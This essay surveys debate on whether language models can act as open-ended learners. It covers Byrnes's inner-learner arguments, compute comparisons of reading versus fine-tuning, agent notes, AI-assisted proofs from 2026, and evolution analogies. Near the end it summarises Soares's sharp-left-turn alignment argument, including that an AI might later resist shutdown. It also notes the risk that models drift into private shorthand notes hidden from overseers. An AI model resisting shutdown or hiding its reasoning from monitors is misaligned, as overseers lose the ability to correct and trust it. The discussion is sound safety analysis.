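In creating VAD-CFR, AlphaEvolve changed the procedure itself, not only its numerical settings. But at least two of VAD-CFR's main ideas extend published methods, and people wrote the framework around it. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a broader search in which language models write the entire update rule, while people fix the network's architecture, the optimizer and the training settings.

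Using a language model to write the code weakens Byrnes's argument that an outer search supplies information too slowly to design a complicated learning algorithm. The argument holds for random changes, where every useful bit of information has to come from test results. A language model also contributes what it learned in training, much of it from human researchers, and can write hundreds of lines before the first test.

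Newer systems let language models control more of the search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several successors to AlphaEvolve, including GigaEvo and ThetaEvolve. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets a coding agent decide which past attempts to build on, where earlier systems used a fixed selection rule. It also clears the agent's context from time to time, which saves computation and helps the agent find new ideas. It is hard to tell which approach works best for learning algorithms. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complained of a "severe lack of comparison" between methods.

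### Writing an algorithm instead of running it internally

A language model can write a learning algorithm as code instead of imitating it with matrix multiplications, which can save a lot of computation even on a single problem. Suppose a model the size of GPT-3 has to fit a linear regression with 20 inputs and 40 examples. To read the data, the model must process at least 840 tokens, which takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds. Writing a 200-token program takes about 3.5 × 10¹³, and the program can then solve the problem exactly with about 19,000 more. This saves computation only if the program can read the data from a file, so that the model doesn't have to process it.

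Discovering a *new* algorithm takes far more computation because the model has to test many candidates, but this search only has to be done once, as with Lion. People can also inspect the finished code, whereas they may not know that a network contains an inner learner. However, readable code can take work to understand, as the unnecessary steps in VAD-CFR and in Lion's first version show.

### Turning trained weights into code

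The reverse step would be to extract a learning algorithm from a trained network and rewrite it as efficient code, as Byrnes's "superintelligent compiler" would. So far, researchers have managed this only for small or simple cases. In 2024, Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao and colleagues built MIPS, a program that converts small recurrent networks into Python. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers.

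Researchers have also written out part of a learned reinforcement learning rule by hand. They trained a network to supply one term of the rule, studied what it had learned, and wrote a new formula based on it. The formula matched the best existing methods on simulated robots. Among inner learners, the clearest case is von Oswald and colleagues' five-layer transformer for linear regression, whose algorithm a programmer could write in a few lines.

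These efforts succeeded because the network was tiny or researchers already had a good idea of what to look for. TabPFN meets neither condition, and nobody has yet translated its learning algorithm into ordinary code. For now, having a language model write a new algorithm is much easier than recovering one from a network that already works.

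## A language model that must learn a new field from its context

A language model can write a learning algorithm as code, but it can also learn directly from the text in its context while its weights stay fixed. It can learn an invented word or the layout of an unfamiliar program this way. Researchers disagree about whether it could also learn a whole new field, with hundreds of ideas that depend on one another. Reading a textbook takes less computation than fine-tuning on it, but keeping the textbook in context adds computation to every later answer. In the closest real test so far, a model trained on old text learned very little from unfamiliar material. The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in autumn 2026 suggest that much stronger models can make substantial progress by writing their results down.

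### Byrnes's argument from millions of updates

In March 2026, Byrnes returned to inner learners with an argument about imitation. Suppose a Deep Q-Network (DQN) starts with random weights and gradually learns to play the Atari game Breakout. A transformer trains on the record of the DQN's play to predict each move. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue playing on its own. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate the skill a learner has already reached. But over the next 10 million moves, the real DQN would discover strategies that appear nowhere in the record. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not discover them, even if its context could hold all 10 million moves.

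The Deep Q-Network's later play depends on a long series of weight updates, each starting from the result of the one before. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out, in code that changes real weights. Doing that means running the original learning algorithm rather than imitating it. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would eventually find the Deep Q-Network's own algorithm, but it would need unlimited computing power. Training a transformer searches only the computations that a transformer can perform with fixed weights.

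Byrnes makes the same argument about people. A language model might imitate a person, Joe, as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the month of study in a way that would also work for a subject missing from its training data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and suggested that longer contexts might provide much of the learning it needs. Byrnes replies that human geniuses sealed in a building for 100 years would come out with new sciences, but language models with fixed weights would not.

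In one thought experiment, developers remove linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data, along with everything that relies on it. They then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask it to solve problems and extend the theory. Byrnes expects the model to fail badly. In this view, a model can use a set of connected concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights, because its training data contained many examples of people using them.

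Training would probably not fix this, because a model that already knows a lot gains little from learning during a task. Byrnes also argued in a 2021 essay that, to produce a system with a powerful inner learner, gradient descent would have to build an understanding of the world in the weights and also create a second mechanism that builds understanding in the activations.

One commenter objected that models must be doing some learning, since they now finish programming tasks that take people eight hours. Byrnes answered that a person who had read code day and night for a century could do such tasks without learning anything new, by combining familiar ideas in new ways. If that is right, success on ordinary work reveals little about learning inside the network, because the weights already contain most of what the work requires.

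### How far one forward pass can go

Information in a transformer moves upwards through the layers. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 produced for earlier tokens, but nothing from layer 11 or above. This limits how many new ideas a model can build on top of each other. For example, a model trained on linear algebra can recognise the word "eigenvector" (a vector that a matrix stretches without turning) in its first few layers. A model that first encounters the word in its context must find the definition, then work out what a matrix does to a vector, and so on. Each step takes at least one layer, and only the layers above can use its result.

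A typical model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token. For a text of 100,000 tokens, Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives a serial depth of:

80 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 6,880 steps

By a rough count, one update of the best-known Deep Q-Network, published in 2015, takes about 130 serial steps, forwards through its five layers and back. A single pass through the language model therefore has enough serial steps for at most about 50 updates. The Deep Q-Network updates its weights once every four moves, so 10 million moves take 2.5 million updates. One commenter thought Byrnes should have based the whole argument on this limit on serial steps, which applies however developers train the transformer.

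The limit applies to what a model can do before it writes anything, and models are getting better at this. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining. Since depth has grown slowly, newer models probably do more useful computation in each layer. That could raise the number of updates in one pass towards 50, but not to millions.

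### The reply: written text, the attention cache and reinforcement learning

The main reply is that a language model can learn over many passes. When it writes a token, the result of its last layer becomes the input to its first layer, so the next pass can build on it. Each token adds another 6,880 steps. The 2.5 million updates need about 325 million steps, or 47,000 tokens, which is fewer than many models write on one hard problem.

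Byrnes had anticipated this and wrote that replacing one pass with 10,000 passes of written reasoning would change nothing, which is too strong if only serial depth is considered. But a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits, and the 2015 Deep Q-Network has about 1.7 million weights. Writing those weights out once, at 16 bits each, would take 1.6 million tokens. The language model would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to write them, while the update itself takes about 2.4 billion operations in explicit code, so the run-time overhead would be a factor of close to 100 million.

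A model would do better to record conclusions, such as "aim for the left edge to dig a tunnel", or to write and run a Q-learning program, than to write out all the weights. The overhead is enormous only if what it must learn can't be expressed in a few words or a short program.

Second, the *attention cache*, the keys and values that the model stores for earlier tokens, can serve as a set of updated weights. It is large enough to do so. In many 70-billion-parameter models, groups of attention heads share keys and values, so the model stores about 164,000 numbers per token. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the cache holds 16 billion numbers, nearly 10,000 times the number of weights in the Deep Q-Network. Dherin and colleagues also showed that material in the context can have the same effect as a weight change.

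Some evidence suggests that models keep information in the cache that they did not write down. In *Memento*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks, summarise each block in a short note, and continue from the notes after deleting the blocks. About 30,000 examples were enough to teach this. The cache's peak size fell to between a third and a half of what it had been, and the models produced text almost twice as fast. The notes' keys and values still held traces of the deleted reasoning, and the models kept using them. But a transformer never revises an entry in its cache, so although it can store a great deal there in parallel, it still has to work through a long chain of revisions in the text.

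Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, and people seldom write notes for a language model. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the final result of a task, so it strengthens whatever notes and uses of the cache helped produce that result. One commenter expected the pressure to learn within a task to grow as training tasks get longer.

### How the exchange ended

Byrnes extended the claim to reinforcement learning, arguing that no form of meta-training would produce an open-ended learner. When a commenter proposed a recurrent network with an extremely large state, Byrnes agreed that the state could in principle imitate a billion weights of a different learning algorithm, but did not expect training to find such a network and thought it would run with an overhead of many orders of magnitude. The 2026 argument therefore still depends partly on an estimate of run-time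 overhead, for which Byrnes pointed to an older discussion.

Much of the argument concerned evidence from games. Byrnes distrusts experiments like Laskin and colleagues' because the imitator might have learned from its teacher how to play instead of how to learn. Byrnes proposed to stop recording the teacher well before it reaches its best play, then check whether the imitator keeps improving beyond anything in the record. A commenter thought a published graph showed this, but later conceded having misread it. Another commenter trained an LSTM to imitate UCB on bandit games of 50 steps and reported that it continued to learn up to step 100. This does extend past the training length, though UCB needs to store only a few numbers.

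In a related discussion, another commenter saw no reason in principle why imitation couldn't teach a system to run a learning algorithm, including its weight updates. Byrnes agreed for the case where engineers have already written a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings. Imitation can then find the settings that best match the teacher, and the resulting algorithm would run as ordinary code. The commenter, who had long argued that in-context learning alone would not be enough, now leaned towards a modest solution in which developers occasionally fine-tune a model on its own reasoning.

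Byrnes also doubted that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. A commenter cited a newly published AI system for mathematics as evidence that they could. Byrnes pointed out that this system relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, while human mathematicians had managed for centuries without it. Byrnes then stopped arguing the point, saying time would tell.

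### Reading a textbook and fine-tuning on it

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has to learn from a textbook of 100,000 tokens. Reading it takes two operations per parameter for each token, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ in total. Fine-tuning takes three times as many operations per token, so three passes over the book take about 1.3 × 10¹⁷.

This comparison leaves out attention. While the model reads, each token attends to an average of 50,000 earlier tokens, which adds another 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations and nearly doubles the total. Fine-tuning can avoid most of this extra computation if the book is cut into short pieces. With attention included, fine-tuning takes roughly five times as much computation as reading.

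The order reverses once people start asking questions. If the book stays in context, every layer has to compare each new token with all 100,000 of the book's tokens.

| | Book in context | Three passes of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to take in the book | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Operations per token afterwards | 4.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Extra memory afterwards | 33 gigabytes | None, if all users share the new weights |

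If each question and its answer take 1,000 tokens, fine-tuning uses less total computation than keeping the book in context after about 380 questions. If the system discards the cache and processes the book again for every question, fine-tuning uses less after five.

Memory can matter more than arithmetic. All users share the model's 140 gigabytes of weights, but 32 users with 32 different books need more than a terabyte of cache. The chips have to read all of that cache to generate one more token for each user. Fine-tuning also needs about 1.1 terabytes, for the gradients and Adam's running averages, but only during training.

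Longer contexts make the difference larger. NVIDIA reports that at a context of 2 million tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model with full attention took 35 times as long as one using end-to-end test-time training. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that about 40 million tokens of text and audio could represent several months of work experience. In the 70-billion-parameter model, storing that context would take 13 terabytes, and attending to it would take about 750 times as much arithmetic as applying the weights. For this reason, *dynamic evaluation*, named after the technique of training a model on text while it reads, argues that updating weights may need much less computation than using ever longer contexts.

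Three passes of fine-tuning may not teach the subject, however, because models often need to see a fact in many wordings before they can use it freely. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Yang, Band and colleagues used a language model to expand 1.3 million tokens of books and articles into 455 million tokens of new text about the same material, and trained on the result. At that ratio, a 100,000-token textbook becomes 35 million tokens. Generating this text and training on it would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the break-even point would rise from 380 questions to about 75,000.

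An intermediate method is to train the cache. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) uses gradient descent to make a small set of keys and values that replaces a much larger cache. The training takes extra computation in advance, but many users of the same document can share the result. The model's weights don't change, but this isn't in-context learning in the usual sense, because an explicit training program does the learning.

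### Tests with unfamiliar material

Fine-tuning works better than in-context learning in some experiments and worse in others. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages with exact grammars, so that a model could not already know them. Most models did better with fine-tuning on new strings of the same kind as the examples. But Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2025 that models often draw more flexible conclusions from facts in their context than from facts they were fine-tuned on. For example, a model fine-tuned on "A is larger than B" may fail to say that B is smaller than A, although it can easily do so when the sentence is in the prompt. Adding such inferences to the training text reduced the problem.

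Fine-tuning can also teach a model the style of its training texts more than their content. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model on astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The share of its continuations that clearly stated this view fell from 3.3% to 1.9%, and the model mainly picked up the old writers' speculative, hedging style. Changing the weights therefore does not guarantee the deeper understanding that Byrnes associates with it.

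The best-known test with an actual textbook involves Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Researchers gave language models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. By 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate about as well as a person who had studied the same material. This is weaker evidence against Byrnes than it seems, because Aycock and colleagues found later that year that nearly all the benefit came from the translated examples, which language models were already known to learn from, and very little from the grammatical explanations. They also got similar results by fine-tuning an ordinary translation model.

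Filtering training data is a partial version of the linear algebra experiment. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training models with 7 billion parameters. The models lacked this knowledge and resisted hundreds of millions of tokens of fine-tuning meant to restore it, but they could still use it when it appeared in the prompt. This result favours in-context learning, but it isn't a close match to Byrnes's case because the models had learned plenty of other biology and had to answer questions, not extend a theory.

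Models trained only on old text come closer to having to learn a new field from their context. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, when there were no digital computers or programming languages. They tested whether it and smaller models of the same kind could learn to program in Python from a few example functions in their context. Each model got 100 attempts at each problem. Every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. The best answer turned an encoding function into a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

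Models with the same architecture but trained on the modern web, which includes code, did far better. Levine and colleagues found that the models trained on old text improve slowly but steadily as they get larger.

Byrnes would predict these results, but the test put the model at a disadvantage in some ways. It was shown a few functions and no textbook. Its training took about a fifteenth of the computation used for GPT-3, which is a weak model by current standards. Poor scans also slowed its learning. In a controlled comparison, training on conventionally scanned text was 30% as efficient as training on text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The model had also learned about the United Nations, so some text from after its cut-off had got into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents another model of this kind, with an earlier cut-off.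 No such model is yet nearly as strong as the best modern models, so nobody knows whether the slow improvement would continue to that level.

### Notes in place of weight changes

People who work with AI agents already let them write notes as a substitute for weight updates. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this could be enough for most practical purposes. When an agent finishes a task, it writes a few short memories that stay in its context and detailed documentation that it can search later. In the post's example, the context holds a million tokens and each task uses up to 500,000, which leaves 500,000 for memories. If the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it can work for 50 days before it runs out of space. By then a new model may be available to compress the old notes.

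Keeping those memories in context would take a lot of storage and computation. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 500,000 tokens take up 164 gigabytes, more than the weights, and attending to them takes about nine times as much arithmetic as applying the weights. Documentation avoids this because the agent loads only what it needs. A commenter on the post described *recursive language models*, which go further by keeping even the prompt outside the context and using code to search it. With GPT-5, the typical computing bill stayed about the same, but the runs took several times as long.

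Writing good notes is hard because the model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training this skill directly. One copy does a task and writes notes, then other copies attempt similar and unrelated tasks with those notes. The reward depends on how well all the copies do, with a penalty for longer notes. The unrelated tasks teach the model when to ignore a note. The post presents this as an untested sketch.

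Early agents had trouble on long runs even when they could keep notes. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models manage a simulated vending machine for more than 20 million tokens, with a notepad and a searchable database. In some runs, even the better models forgot orders or misread delivery dates and never recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the context filled up, so lack of space was apparently not the main cause. Models have improved a great deal since.

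A comparison of methods for continual learning (learning throughout a system's working life) found that methods that kept new lessons in the prompt adapted quickly to each stage but did worse on later tasks. Better models may not remove this drawback. Models that had the lessons trained into their weights improved more steadily but had difficulty replacing outdated facts.

Byrnes objects to notes more strongly, with the example of a person from 30,000 BC who is given a database with the contents of 1,000 textbooks and asked for a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Without years of study, this person would not understand the first entry on laser safety or the entries explaining it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that in-context learning recombines ideas a model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones.

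The comparison exaggerates the difficulty for a language model, which already understands most published science and can read a textbook in minutes. It applies better to a field that doesn't exist yet. Even there, a model could work through the subject step by step in notes, defining each new idea in terms of the last. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that writing notes, retrieving them and occasionally training them into the weights may be enough, and that the remaining obstacles may be mostly practical, such as the expense of frequent updates. It also suggests that something more basic may be missing, since language models have a sharp boundary between context and weights, while brains have memory systems that work on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

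Fixed weights have a safety advantage. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself after every piece of feedback. People can also read an agent's notes, although rewarding short notes could push models towards a private shorthand.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Six months after Byrnes's argument, AI systems began to solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An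 Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026).

The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines of Lean. At ten tokens a line, that is about 170 million tokens, far more than fit in a context of one million. Claude must therefore have kept most of its results in files and built on them without having them all in context. The new intermediate results could not have been in its training data. This is good evidence against the strongest form of Byrnes's claim, because a system of language models extended a body of theory far beyond what anyone had written.

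It is weaker evidence about new *concepts*, because a proof can be very long and still consist mostly of familiar ideas in new combinations, and these models had been trained on nearly everything published on number theory and fluid flow. People also contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. In the Navier–Stokes case, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

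Lean also makes notes unusually reliable. Once it has checked a result, an agent can use that result without reading the proof. Few subjects outside mathematics have a comparable checker, so Byrnes's reservation about the earlier mathematics system applies here too.

The weights may not have stayed fixed either. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, kept training during the contest on variations of those problems. OpenAI and Anthropic own their models and could have done the same, although accounts of the work describe agents, not further training. The clearest case of fixed weights is the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved it in November on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof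 Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). The startup was using an unreleased Anthropic model, so it probably could not change the weights.

A direct test of Byrnes's prediction would need a model as strong as these whose training data excluded the field it has to learn. Linear algebra would be a difficult choice because physics, statistics and computer science all depend on it, so removing it from the training data would also remove much of modern science.

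## Evolution and the brain

Evolution is an outer search that produced an inner learner, the human brain. The brain can master almost any subject, from cooking to quantum mechanics, starting with almost no knowledge of it. It also runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip can draw 700 watts. This seems to contradict Byrnes's prediction that a learner found by automated search will run slowly.

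### Why the brain avoids the overhead

An algorithm found by gradient descent has a run-time overhead because engineers choose the network's architecture and the chip before training starts. In evolution, by contrast, a mutation can change the types of neuron, how they connect or how a connection strengthens with use. Natural selection then acts on the whole animal, so the learning rule and the cells that carry it out evolved together. A circuit that stores memories can therefore have its own kinds of neuron and does not have to imitate memory with neurons specialised for other tasks, such as recognising faces.

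The brain's hardware runs its learning algorithm without a layer of software in between. It is still not the fastest possible machine for that algorithm, because neurons rarely send more than a few hundred signals a second and evolution could only modify cells that already existed.

The overhead does affect procedures that people learn during their lives, such as long multiplication. Suppose someone takes 20 seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse carries one signal a second, the neocortex uses more than 2 × 10¹⁵ signals during the calculation, while a processor needs one instruction. Most of those signals are unrelated to the multiplication, but most of the arithmetic a language model does when it adds two numbers is also unrelated to the addition.

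Engineers could copy evolution by searching for a chip and an algorithm together. But manufacturing a new chip takes months, so the search could test very few designs unless it simulated them, and simulation is slow.

### A small genome and a large brain

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that people learn almost everything they know after birth, because the genome is too small to contain it. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each one holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 775 megabytes, which have to describe the entire body. If each of the neocortex's 100 trillion synapses stored one bit, the neocortex would hold 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times as much as the genome.

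Byrnes later added a correction after a reader pointed out that the number of synapses is not the same as the amount of information they store. If 100 trillion synapses formed a perfectly regular grid, they would store nothing, because a short description could reproduce the pattern. Byrnes thinks the conclusion holds even under very cautious assumptions, but gives no calculation.

A less favourable estimate came from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated from memory experiments in 1986 that an adult retains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is less than the genome holds. His figure is probably too low because it leaves out much of what the brain learns about seeing and moving, but comparing totals does not settle the question. Better evidence is that people know things such as chess and calculus, which are far too recent for evolution to have put them in the genome.

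The small genome also helps explain why evolution produced animals that learn. The genome could not hold terabytes of facts, so animals that needed to understand their surroundings had to learn about them. Byrnes compares this constraint to regularisation, a family of training methods that limit how much a model can memorise.

Gradient descent has much more storage available than evolution does. GPT-3 can store far more in its weights than in its activations, so training can put most of what the model needs directly into the weights. In the brain, the inner learner has far more storage than the outer search (evolution). Byrnes's correction does not affect this comparison of capacity. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's network is closer to the brain in this respect because it has far more activations than weights.

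### How long each trial takes

A developer who copied evolution directly would start an inner learner with no knowledge, let it learn until it reached human level, score the result, then change the algorithm and start again. A person takes many years to learn that much. Byrnes accepted that a machine might be faster, but expected each trial of early versions to take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year.

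If a trial takes three months, a ten-year project has time for 40 rounds. A round that shows only which of two algorithms is better gives at most one bit, or 40 bits over the whole project. Testing 1,000 algorithms at once and keeping the best gives about 10 bits per round, or 400 in total. That is enough for a small change like DQNReg, but not for a few thousand lines of code. Byrnes concluded that such a search could only adjust a few settings in a human-designed algorithm. In practice, programmers would use ordinary engineering rather than wait decades. They would study each result, work out what had gone wrong and run smaller tests.

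Evolution's trials were slow too, but it had much more time. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 15,000 generations of 20 years. It inherited most of its brain from a long line of earlier animals, many of which had much shorter lives.

The figure of 40 bits assumes that the search uses only a final score. Gradient descent uses a number for every parameter, and it can make adjustments before a trial finishes. The search that found DiscoRL, for example, repeatedly adjusted its learning rule while agents were still using it. However, frequent adjustments can favour rules that learn quickly at first over rules that would do better after several months.

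Short simulated tasks also provide far more information. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaStar, whose outer algorithm used many gigabytes of experience from StarCraft games. TabPFN trained on more than 100 synthetic tables a second. But short tasks reward short-term learning. TabPFN learns from one table in seconds and AdA adapts to a new task in minutes, but neither had to build up knowledge over years during training. The short tests in the search for Lion had a similar problem. Short trials are enough only if the learner they produce keeps improving when it has more time.

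Starting from a pretrained model shortens the trials in another way, because the model can already interpret most of the text it is given. Byrnes's example gives such a model a new textbook and an hour to study it. A developer who runs 1,000 of these trials at a time can complete 8.8 million in a year. If each trial ends in a pass or a fail, the results supply up to 8.8 million bits, or about a megabyte. Byrnes considered this the case where the comparison with evolution was most likely to hold, and called it "probably the weakest link" in that part of the essay. His main objections to it, such as the model's weak incentive to learn, did not concern time.

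Developers now train language models in roughly this way, using reinforcement learning on long tasks. The trial-length argument is therefore still a good reason to doubt that a search will find a human-level learner from scratch, but it is only weak evidence against training improving an existing model's ability to learn.

### The sharp left turn

Human abilities have grown enormously over the past 100,000 years, while the brain has changed little. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicted a comparable leap in AI, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expects some AI system to eventually start working well far outside its training and to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would probably not need training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution selecting for good rocket engineers. Soares also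 points out that humans overtook other animals suddenly. With machines, people fly faster and higher than any bird and carry much heavier loads.

Soares warns that the system's abilities may carry over to new situations while its *alignment*, its tendency to do what its developents intend, does not. Evolution selected apes for passing on their genes by giving them hunger and a sex drive. Humans now understand what evolution selected for, but they still eat for pleasure and use contraception.

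Soares explains the difference with an "attractor well". Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so they all pull a system towards greater ability. Nothing pulls its goals towards the developers' goals as strongly. A system that accepted being switched off during training might later resist, because it can achieve very little once it is off.

An AI system could make this leap without redesigning itself. Humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their brains, and Soares calls the crucial property "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous".

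### Pope's billionfold gap

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the human leap had a cause that is missing from AI training. Brains improved smoothly, he argues, and the leap came when culture let their learning accumulate across generations. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, after which evolution makes one small change to the species' genes. In most animals, death erases nearly everything the brain has learned, but human culture passes some of it on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

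Pope argues that to repeat the leap for the same reasons, developers would have to create an obvious inner optimizer whose training objective does not mention human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer algorithm, and let it run without supervision. In practice, however, developers put their computing power into one large training run instead of millions of tiny ones, and gradient descent does not erase the model after every update.

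Experiments with two-level training also gave Pope little reason to expect a large gap. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Other researchers then removed almost all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance.

Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, either by helping with AI research or by gathering its own training data. But he expects neither to release several orders of magnitude of unused learning at once, as culture did for humans.

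### Objections from animal learning

Many animals also learn from their parents. In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, one critic argued that if passing on knowledge were enough to produce a civilisation, other species would have built one too. Pope answered that animals already pass on as much knowledge as their methods allow. Lion cubs learn to hunt by watching adults, which gives each generation about the same advantage, but the techniques do not keep improving.

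A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose each generation inherits a fraction *r* of the previous generation's knowledge and discovers an amount *g* for itself. Knowledge then levels off at:

g / (1 − r)

With g = 10, the limit is 20 if half the knowledge survives, 100 if 90% survives and 1,000 if 99% survives. If all of it survives, there is no limit. This supports Pope's answer, but it also supports the critic's view that a small change could have started the human leap, much as a virus causes an epidemic once each patient infects more than one other person. If AI systems are near a similar threshold, a small improvement in how they keep knowledge could matter a great deal.

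Another commenter doubted that culture alone was enough. Meerkats that inherited everything their ancestors knew would probably still live like meerkats, only somewhat more successfully. A species also needs brains that can use the accumulated knowledge, and it is not obvious that this ability grew smoothly.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) asked why the gap had to be a factor of billions, when an inner optimizer only needs to be better than the outer one at the things that matter. He also thought that AI systems doing AI research would closely resemble human culture, since each generation would help train the next. Pope explained in a comment on the *Response* that the three conditions apply only to a leap with the same causes as the human one. Pope's argument therefore removes a piece of evidence for a leap in AI but does not show that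 a leap is impossible.

### Which ratio each side measures

Much of the disagreement comes from matching evolution and the brain to different parts of an AI system. Soares compares training to evolution and the trained model to a human. The inner learning is then any learning the model does with its weights fixed, such as learning from its context. Pope instead compares the brain's learning rule to gradient descent. This agrees with Byrnes's 2021 analogy, in which the genome corresponds to the source code, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and an adult to the trained model. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers who try out different training methods.

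Pope confirmed in the comments that the billionfold figure compares evolution with the brain's update rule, not with in-context learning. A commenter who summarised Pope's argument compared computing power instead, and said that because training used far more of it than running the models did, preserving everything a model learned in context would not release a process stronger than gradient descent. Another commenter objected that in-context learning is much faster than gradient descent. Both commenters can be right, because learning from a prompt takes far fewer examples than retraining, but the original training took vastly more computation than reading a prompt.

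A later comment asked whether reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, had brought back a second level of optimisation. In reinforcement learning, such a model may work on a hard problem for thousands of steps before the outer algorithm changes its weights once. Suppose each update uses 1,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so the ratio depends heavily on what one counts:

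| What is compared | Inner | Outer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain updates and evolutionary steps | 1.2 billion | 1 | 1.2 billion |
| The same, counting only what culture keeps | 120,000 | 1 | 120,000 |
| Tokens in one attempt and weight updates | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Operations per weight for each token | 2 | 6 | 1/3 |

The reasoning model has a large gap in the number of steps between its two levels, though the gap is about 24,000 times smaller than Pope's figure for the brain. The outer algorithm still does more computation than the inner one.

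A reply to that comment pointed out further differences from evolution. Gradient descent can learn from the contents of a chain of thought, while evolution cannot copy an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps its weights when a chain ends, so it does not start from nothing. Agents that leave notes for later agents preserve even more, as a culture does.

### Byrnes's 2025 review

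Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed predictions, but still expects a leap. He argues that progress needs new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and a way to keep building on them. In his view, Pope's argument deals only with how people produce and pass on ideas. Mathematicians can do all three with only pens and paper, without new data or bigger brains.

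Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which AI systems become able to learn in this open-ended way without human help. Reaching that point does not depend on any particular ratio between inner and outer optimisation. The change could be gradual, and Byrnes thought it might take a couple of years.

To show why this could be dangerous, Byrnes replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary designer who wants humans to have many descendants. Ev gives them a learning algorithm and some useful drives, such as a taste for sweet food, and tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago. She then leaves them alone until 2025, when she returns to find ice cream, video games, contraception and drugs that suppress hunger. People still have the drives she designed, but their inventions have given them choices she never expected. Byrnes acknowledges that developers can supervise AI systems much more closely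 than Ev supervised humans.

In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that public AI models could not yet select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree, and that no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. The proofs of autumn 2026 have made that assessment out of date, at least in mathematics, where Lean can reject invalid ideas.

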